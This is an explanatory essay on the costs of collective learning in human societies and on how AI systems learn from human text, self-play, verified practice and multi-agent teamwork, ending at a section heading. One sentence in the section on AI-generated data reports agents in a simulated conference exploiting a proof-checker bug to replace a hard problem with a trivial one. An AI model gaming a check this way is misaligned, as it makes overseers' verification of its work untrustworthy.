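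Scientists rely on each other's publications, and they increasingly work in teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Papers by teams received more citations than papers by single authors, and the gap grew. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

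Some of this growth could come from expensive equipment that many people have to share. But even in mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. Specialisation is a likely reason, since a problem may require several kinds of expertise that each take years to acquire. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a paper with more authors also has more people to publicise it, and good scientists may attract collaborators more easily. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much better the same scientists did by working together, or whether one of them could have done the work alone with more time.

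## What collective learning costs human societies

Much of what a society spends on collective learning, starting with food, goes to people who can't yet contribute to it. A scientist who joins a research team has usually spent 20 years or more in education. Other people fed and taught them for most of that time, and they produced no science until the end.

### Feeding a child's brain

An adult's brain uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest. The figure is about 8% for monkeys and apes and 3–4% for most other mammals, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues combined scans of brain size with scans of glucose use. They found that the brain's energy use peaks in childhood, when it equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism,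 or 43% of the child's daily energy needs.

Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) reports that the brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, at twice the adult amount, and that the body grows most slowly at around the same age. Researchers had thought the brain's energy burden was greatest at birth, when the brain is largest compared with the body. Kuzawa concludes that children grow slowly because their brains leave little energy for anything else. The timing is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it.

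Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, compared how much food people of each age ate and produced in three foraging societies, the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Hadza of Tanzania. In all three, children produced less than they ate until their mid to late teens, so other people had to provide the rest. By age 15, they had eaten more than 25% of the food they could expect to eat in their lives but had produced less than 5% of what they could expect to produce. Chimpanzees feed themselves from about age five, according to *The importance of elders*.

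Kaplan and colleagues think this is worthwhile because people eat foods that are rich but hard to get, such as large game and buried roots. Learning to get them takes years, but a skilled adult can then feed several other people. *The importance of elders* estimates that hunter-gatherers produce 66% of their lifetime's food after the age of 30, compared with 21% for chimpanzees.

Later studies suggest that learning to forage takes less time than this theory implies. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* found that ten-year-olds already bring in about half as much as they will at 20. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* describes a study of about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places, in which hunters peaked in their early thirties and stayed near that peak for longer than the theory had assumed. Teenagers also find more food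 because they get stronger, not only because they get more skilful. We therefore can't count all of childhood as time needed for learning.

### The cultural brain hypothesis

Natural selection should favour large brains only where their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, the benefit comes from holding useful knowledge, which an animal can work out for itself or learn from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a computer model of what would follow if this were true.

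The model starts with 50 groups of ten simulated animals and runs for 200,000 generations. Each animal inherits a brain size, a tendency to learn from others rather than alone, a tendency to learn from animals other than its parent, and some ability to pick out those that know most. It learns once when young and may learn again during a longer youth. One animal in ten then moves to another group, and every animal either dies or survives to breed.

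An animal with a brain of size *b* and no knowledge has a *b*²/10,000 chance of dying before it can breed. The risk is 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk and helps the animal have more offspring, but the size of its brain limits how much knowledge it can hold.

Copying is worthwhile only when there is enough to copy. An animal with a brain of size 50 might fill half of it by learning on its own, giving it 25 units of knowledge. If it copies a parent who has 40 units, and 90% survives the copying, it gets 36. But if the parent has only 20, it gets 18 and would have done better on its own. When Muthukrishna and colleagues started their model with animals that only copied, animals that learned on their own soon replaced them, because none of the copiers yet knew anything worth copying.

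Once a group has enough knowledge, several changes reinforce each other. The group can support more members, and a larger group gives learners more to copy. Animals that are good at copying then do better, as do those that spend longer learning from adults other than their parents. They learn more, which lets them sustain larger brains, which can hold more knowledge.

The model predicts that brain size, group size and the length of youth increase together, mainly in species whose members learn a lot from each other. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared the simulated species with published data on primates. The table gives the correlations, and a negative one means that one trait tends to fall as the other rises.

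| Traits compared | Simulated species that mostly copy | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The signs in the copying column match the primate data, but this is a fairly easy test because the primate correlations were already known and other theories also predict that primates in bigger groups have bigger brains. The correlation of 0.69 falls to 0.36 after allowing for the resemblance between related species. The match is poorest for the length of youth, which the model represents only as the chance of a second round of copying. A better test is whether brain size and group size are less closely related in animals that copy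 less, as the model predicts. That seems to be true of hoofed animals and carnivores, although Muthukrishna and colleagues say there are few published data on such species.

Most simulated species never accumulated more knowledge than one animal could have worked out alone. Species that began as solitary learners and did accumulate more needed nearly perfect copying, ancestors who were good at learning alone, and surroundings in which a little knowledge saved many lives. This may explain why many animals copy each other but only humans came to depend so heavily on copying.

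A species that depends on copying needs a constant supply of knowledge to offset the burden of its members' large brains. If copying got worse or the knowledge disappeared, selection would favour smaller brains again. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect that once brains can't get any bigger, people will hold more knowledge by dividing it among specialists, teaching it in schools, or having children later so that they can study for longer.

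### Starting again each generation

A child who attends school from age six to 18, for 900 hours a year, receives nearly 11,000 hours of lessons. EU countries spent an average of 4.8% of GDP on public education in 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU education spending stabilises, but continuous support for teachers remains essential* (2026). This was 9.7% of all public spending, and teachers were the largest item. According to the World Bank's *Education Finance Watch 2024* (2024), low-income countries spend no more than $55 per child a year, which the Bank considers too little for children to learn properly.

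These figures leave out a large part of the cost. Governments pay only about three quarters of the world's education spending, and families pay most of the rest. Older students also give up wages to study, and parents do the unpaid work of teaching their children to talk, dress and behave.

Most of this spending replaces knowledge that a society is about to lose. The economist Benjamin Jones points out that an owner can hand over a machine or a building in a day, but not what they know. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008), he notes that each person is born knowing little and can absorb information only at a limited rate. Even when knowledge is preserved in textbooks, each new worker has to learn it. If people work for 45 years, a society has to replace about 2% of its trained workers every year just to know as much as it did before.

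### The burden of knowledge

People who want to discover something new must first learn much of what others have discovered, and there is more to learn every year. Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". He reasoned that inventors could respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower subject, and looked for signs of both in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patents did not give inventors' ages, so he used a website that listed Americans' birthdays to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

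Inventors were getting their first patent later, by about 0.66 years per decade. The exact rate is uncertain because the inventors whose ages could be found were not a random sample, and this part of the study had to be limited to people who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35. But the average age at first patent rose in most of the 36 fields examined. Inventors were also specialising more, with the chance that someone working alone would change fields between one patent and the next falling by about 6% per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and team size rose in all 36 fields.

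He also compared fields, measuring how much there was to know in each by counting the earlier patents an invention cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more to know, inventors specialised more and worked in bigger teams, but surprisingly they were hardly any older at their first patent. The average age was about 29 in nearly every field, from furniture to nuclear technology.

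Jones explains this by what people choose to study. If a field takes a lot of learning, fewer people enter it, and those who do face less competition. This continues until no field offers a better living than another for the same amount of study. People in every field then study for about as long, but those in a field with more to learn cover a smaller share of it. If everyone has time to learn 12 units of knowledge, one person can master a field that has 12, while a field with 48 needs a team of four. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

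Longer study leaves less time for discovery. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) found that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. If raw ability peaks in youth, people are also spending more of their best years as students.

The burden does not have to grow forever. A new theory can replace many separate facts with something simpler, and better teaching can get students to the frontier sooner. Jones mentions both possibilities, but the trends in his patent data suggest that neither had been enough to stop the burden from growing.

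### Are new ideas getting more expensive?

If each researcher has more to learn and less time to use that knowledge, a society should need more researchers to keep making progress at the same rate. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues report this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

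An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method in detail. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing firms' research spending by the average pay of men with degrees. Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The fall is eightfold if each firm's spending is counted only in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader count. The paper also found declines in other areas.

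| What the research was meant to improve | Average fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | about 5% |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Growth of individual US firms | about 10% |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 5.1% |

A decline of 6.8% a year halves research productivity about every ten years. Across the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

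Critics object to measuring progress in percentages. In a commentary, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth finds it odd to expect a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling something that is already millions of times larger than it was at the start. After 20 doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did. If that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did at the start, so research productivity measured this way has risen.

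Bloom and colleagues use percentages because many theories of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate. Their results are strong evidence against that assumption, but weaker evidence that ideas themselves are harder to find. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

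Another objection is that they never count ideas. If a seed company developed an excellent new variety that farmers didn't buy, yields would stay the same and the research might look unproductive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using 45 years of records on US firms. They found that, over time, firms produced more patents on average for a given amount of research but grew less for a given number of patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports that firms now produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar as in 1977. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article attributes the slower growth to markets, in which the most productive firms no longer gain customers from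 other firms as they used to.

Patents are an imperfect way to count ideas because firms can become more or less willing to apply for them. The same study found that the average patent's effect on its owner's share price had fallen, which could mean either that markets reward good ideas less or that the ideas are less useful. The objection about unsold seeds barely applies to the chip figures, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density, not sales.

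*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) could reconcile some of these findings. It found that research by US manufacturers had a growing effect on their productivity between 1976 and 2018, but that new ideas also made rivals' technology obsolete faster. If so, more research goes into replacing recent inventions, and a firm can gain a lot from it while the economy gains much less. The economists disagree about the cause, but their findings are all compatible with the fact that the US spends far more on research than it used to without growing any faster.

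Even if productivity has fallen, the burden of knowledge may not be the main reason. The easiest discoveries may have come first, leaving harder ones for later researchers however quickly they learn. Benjamin Jones notes that both explanations have similar effects on growth, so we can't use growth figures to tell them apart. His evidence on age and specialisation suggests that the burden is real, but not how much of the decline it causes.

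### Keeping skills alive

A society also has to work to keep what it already knows. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the Polar Inuit, a few hundred people in northwest Greenland who had no regular contact with anyone else. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew the most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, fish spears, or the long entrance tunnels that kept their snow houses warm. Without kayaks they could not reach other Inuit to relearn these skills, and their numbers fell. In the 1860s some Inuit from the Baffin Island area came across them and taught them the skills again.

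The date of the loss is doubtful, because the explorer John Ross had already reported in 1818 that the Polar Inuit had no boats. But the case is clearer than that of Tasmania, because the Polar Inuit took up kayaks and bows again as soon as somebody showed them how. This means they had evidently not abandoned these tools for lack of need. They were intelligent adults with every reason to want a kayak, yet they did not reinvent it in about 40 years.

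Writing preserves only part of what a society knows. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed American weapons designers about how they learned their work. The designers relied heavily on judgment, for instance about when to trust a computer's predictions. They had developed it over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Such tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, is lost when they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a whole generation stopped designing these weapons, their successors would partly have to invent them again, even with the documents. This prediction is untested, because no country with nuclear weapons has stopped designing them for that long and then started again.

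Someone therefore has to keep practising a skill, or at least teaching it, even when nobody needs it. For a small group, this could mean having several kayak makers when one could build all the boats. Nobody seems to have estimated how much societies devote to preserving skills this way, and it would be hard to measure because the same people are usually also doing useful work.

### The cost of working together

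Specialization lets each person learn less, but specialists have to work with each other. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 100 people can form 4,950, so a large group can't rely on everyone talking to everyone else. It needs managers, contracts, meetings and standards, all of which take people's time.

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people specialise, because a village may not have enough customers for a full-time wigmaker. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, think the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. They point out that a city usually has many paediatricians with similar skills. If market size were the only limit, each could specialise further and send other patients to colleagues. But specialists who depend on each other can miscommunicate, shirk, or hold up everyone else's work,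 and these problems grow as the work is divided more finely.

In their model, a team grows until the gain from dividing the work further no longer covers the added coordination cost. Suppose, for example, that specialisation lets each person in a team of *n* produce 10√*n* units, but coordination uses up *n* of them. Each person is left with 10√*n* − *n* units, which is highest when *n* is 25.

| Situation | Best team size | Output per person after coordination |
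|---|---|---|
| Original team | 25 | 25 |
| Coordination costs half as much | 100 | 50 |
| Specialisation produces twice as much | 100 | 100 |

Halving the cost of coordination quadruples the best team size. This is one reason telephones, shared languages and reliable courts can matter so much to what a society can do. In the last row, people spend far more on coordination than the original team did and are still better off. Becker and Murphy expect this to happen as knowledge grows, because there is more for specialists to know. High spending on managers and meetings is therefore not necessarily wasteful.

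The paper is theoretical and the numbers in this example are invented, so neither measures how much a real society loses to coordination. But the paper helps explain why teams in Jones's patent data remained small. Even at the end of the 1990s, with so much knowledge to draw on, patents listed fewer than three inventors on average.

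## What AI systems inherit from human culture and what they learn without it

Human societies have to teach much of their knowledge again in every generation, because children are born knowing so little. A single training run gives a language model a large part of the knowledge that humans have written down. Some other AI systems have learned without any human examples, and developers now train the strongest models both ways.

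### Learning from the written record

A language model gets better at predicting the next word by learning any regularity in its training text that helps, and many of these regularities amount to knowledge. Grammar is enough to predict the word after "the dogs", but completing "people wash nardoo to remove the" requires a fact about an enzyme. Being able to do a calculation helps a model predict its last line reliably.

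Most of this text comes from people passing on what they or others had found out. Chemists identified the enzyme in nardoo long after Burke and Wills died, and other people checked the finding and wrote about it. A traveller using a model trained on their writing can learn in seconds what Burke and Wills, both intelligent men, failed to work out in six weeks.

Models don't inherit most tacit knowledge from text, which leaves out, for example, the judgment that weapons designers acquire through years of practice. Text also contains mistakes, so a model trained only on the records of the Chinese court would learn that dreams predict the future.

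### Are large models a cultural technology?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that we should think of large models as a new way to use what other people know, like writing, print or internet search, rather than as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on letters in the training text by thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers during later training.

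Farrell and colleagues also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which summarise more information than any one person could take in. A baker can respond to the price of flour without knowing about the harvests and shipping costs behind it. The price leaves out nearly all the detail but still lets people coordinate. A large model is a similarly incomplete summary of its training text, and people can use it to rearrange that text in new ways, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. Such summaries are least reliable about whatever they leave out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to housing. Large models likewise tend to be least accurate about situations that were rare in their training data.

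According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Somebody has to do this before there is anything worth copying. They accept that a machine might do this one day, but thought that all such systems in 2025 were very far from human abilities and that making large models bigger would not help. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their article, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

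They are right about where the models' knowledge comes from. But if the development claim is correct, people also get most of their abilities from others, so this doesn't show that the models lack intelligence. A better test is whether a system can find out something nobody has told it. That is difficult for a model that learns only from human text and ratings, but developers can train AI systems in other ways.

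### AlphaZero

In 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method of the Go program AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its programmers gave it the rules, a learning method and a great deal of computing power, but no human games to study and no advice about good play.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). At first, both are practically random. Before each move, the program uses them to look ahead through several hundred positions, concentrating on the most promising lines. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, because it takes some of the consequences into account. The program then adjusts the network to reduce

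(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* is the forecast. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and *π* is the share of the search that went to that move. The first part measures the error in the forecast. If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's first guesses match the results of the search. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves still.

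Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent at its own level. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues point out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would have no successes to learn from.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. DeepMind stopped training it after nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

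AlphaZero is therefore a clear exception to the development claim, at least for skill at board games. Its designers relied on other people's work on search and neural networks, but nobody taught the program how to play well.

The exact rules made this possible, because the program could calculate the consequences of any move correctly with very little computation. It also needed a clear winner, so that it could judge its own games without human judgment. A medical researcher has neither advantage, because nobody can calculate exactly what a new drug will do to a patient, and it may take years to find out. Even in games, programs can run out of new things to learn from self-play. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, fewer strategies are worth playing as the players improve, so their games contain less and less that is new.

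### Practice on problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, as in board games, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. In 2025 and 2026, developers made much more use of this in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeds.

An early example was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started with a language model trained on text. It then gave the model mathematics and coding problems without worked solutions, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 16% to over 70%, and it began to write longer solutions in which it rechecked its steps. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial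 tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as the initial training on text.

This kind of practice still depends on what a model already knows. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a system already produces occasionally. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 tries will include at least one success. If it succeeds once in a billion tries, training will hardly ever have anything to reward. AlphaZero could start from random play because some games end in a win even when both sides move at random, but a program that typed at random would almost never write a valid proof. Training on human text gets a model to the point where some of its attempts work, and it can then improve by practising.

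### Training on AI-generated data

Successful attempts can also become training data for the next model. Developers need new data because, as Genewein and colleagues note, models are growing faster than the supply of new human text.

Training a model on unchecked AI-generated text can make it worse. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's texts mentions washing nardoo, and a new model learns only from a random 1,000 of the first model's texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the new model can't pass it on. If every model learns this way from the one before, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Real models train on far more text and do more than copy it, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that naive training on a model's own output also tends to remove rare cases. Small human populations lose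 rare skills in much the same way. Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original human text in the training data.

Checking prevents models from learning earlier models' mistakes. In one example, a model answers 20% of a set of problems correctly, and its developers keep only the answers that pass a check. The check accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones.

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Share of kept answers that are right |
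|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 96% |

A model that is usually wrong can still produce good training data if a strict check filters its answers. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, because both systems use extra computing power to improve on their first guesses and then learn from the result. But a check can only select from the answers a model produces, so it can't bring back a kind of answer the model no longer gives. Checks can also have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents discovered that a bug in the proof checker let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one.

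### The abstraction barrier

Even a perfect check might not help a model that lacks the concepts it needs. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. It holds that AI systems trained mainly on human text may be limited to concepts people have already formed. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce fundamentally new concepts, because forming them requires an agent that has experience and can connect symbols to the physical world.

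Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models did not have to discover ideas such as force, because the people who wrote their training text already had them.

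They are probably right about this model, but no person in 1650 could have arrived at general relativity by reading alone. Physicists took more than 250 years to get there, with new instruments and many experiments. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues similarly say that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. Physicists would have had the same difficulty. Both examples are better evidence that new theories require new observations than that machines can't form new concepts. A fairer test would be to give a model the observations that Newton had and see whether it could take the next step.

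To test this, researchers need models trained only on old text. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model they trained on English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to write Python, a programming language from 1991, from a few examples. It could write very simple programs or make small changes to the examples. When they gave it a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter, it produced the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text.

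This suggests that a model can infer a little about a subject that did not exist when its training text was written, at least with examples to follow. It is much weaker evidence about scientific discovery. The model is small by current standards, so we would not expect it to find new laws of physics even if a larger one could. Successes would also be hard to interpret, because misdated later text can end up in the training data. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

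### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the inputs that make the zeta function equal zero lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

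The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the argument descends from a method that the mathematician Stepanov used to prove a related hypothesis. The method relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeated ones each time. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* can't be more than *d*, so

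*N* ≤ *d*/*m*.

A polynomial of degree 100 whose zeros are each repeated ten times can have zeros at no more than ten points. If mathematicians can construct a polynomial with zeros repeated many times at the points they want to count, they get a strict limit on the number of points. But whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and found a promising way to apply them to the real problem. By his account, Claude then had the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that from there Claude "far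 outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge's guidance seems to have mattered. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI got most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt each. We can't tell how far Claude would have got without Alpöge, because his account is the main evidence of who contributed what.

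Both relied heavily on earlier mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof also builds on Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics, which already contained a precise, expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. But Mathlib was the only library it used directly, so Claude and Alpöge had to prove everything else in Lean, including results published long ago. Maier puts the total at about 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

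The length of the proof is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is new. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Claude had translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, but people had already found the argument.

Other AI results of 2026 also built on human work. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but built on earlier human research. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that OpenAI's model used difficult human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

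These results refute the view that a system trained on human text can't get beyond what people already know. They are less decisive about the abstraction barrier. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If Claude found a new connection, a believer in the barrier could say it only combined human concepts. But *Limits to Learning* describes Einstein's achievement in much the same way, and that achievement is still considered a discovery.

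Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because Lean can check a proof as reliably as the rules of chess decide a game, and no experiments are needed. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

Mathematicians can't yet say whether Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis contains a fundamentally new concept, because three days after its release nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge chose not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,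 confirmed that both versions are correct. He has also used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements it does not fully prove.

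## What groups of AI agents gain from working and learning together

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that a large number of agents worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

A group of agents can do better than one agent in several ways. Its members can all try the same problem, and the group can keep the best attempt. They can divide the work and do several parts at once. They can also record what they find, so that later agents start from it. Only this last gain, accumulation, is collective learning in the full sense, because a group can make many attempts or divide up a job without knowing any more afterwards.

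### More attempts and divided work

If an agent solves a problem on 10% of its tries, the chance that at least one of *k* independent agents solves it is 1 − 0.9^*k*. That is 41% for five agents, 65% for ten and over 99% for 50. The group benefits only if someone or something can recognise the right answer, and it gains nothing on a problem that no agent could solve alone. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents saw the same record of an earlier success, and in all 24 runs every agent chose the same option.

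The benefit of dividing the work depends on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that a centrally coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, coordination made performance 70% worse.

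How much time a group of agents can save depends heavily on how much of the job has to be done in sequence. If 90 hours of a 100-hour job can be divided and the other ten have to happen in sequence, ten agents could finish in 19 hours, and even a million agents would need at least ten. If 90 hours have to happen in sequence, ten agents would need 91 hours, and misunderstandings between them could easily waste more than the nine hours they save.

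Comparisons between a team and one agent can also be misleading, because the team usually does more computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a test in which Anthropic's multi-agent research system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. We can't tell from that figure how much one agent would have improved with the same computation. Paliskara and colleagues note that a single agent often matches a team of copies of one model.

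### Do more agents make a group more capable?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that large groups of agents mainly add speed. On harder problems, he argues, the gains shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He adds that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

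*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes a related estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists call this kind of loss "stepping on toes", because people in a large team get in each other's way. If the same loss applied at every tenfold increase, the totals would be as follows.

| Increase in number of agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
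|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 to 5 times |
| 100 times | 9 to 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 27 to 125 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 729 to 15,625 times |

Only the first row is Ord's estimate, and the last row is far beyond anything he measured. The table leaves out the main advantage of a group, working in parallel. Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same result. Each agent on the team therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the team could finish in about half the time.

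The best evidence against Naam comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had a shared directory for leaving each other files but no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately. The advantage grew with team size, up to 33 agents. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could.

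Teams of four also beat the best of four separate agents on two open-ended problems. One was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human entry. The other was to pack irregular shapes tightly. The team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best separate agent and a previous record of 0.894.

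Park and colleagues compared teams with the same number of agents working separately, while Ord compared them with one agent working for longer, so their conclusions are compatible. A team can waste less effort than separate agents, which repeat each other's mistakes, and still waste more than one agent that remembers everything it has tried.

Naam's claim about harder problems is more difficult to reconcile with the puzzle that only teams could solve. But even the best teams solved 8% of the puzzles, and 33 agents are far fewer than a million. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Much scientific work has no such measure, so Naam could still be right about the kind of breakthrough he has in mind.

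### Societies of thought

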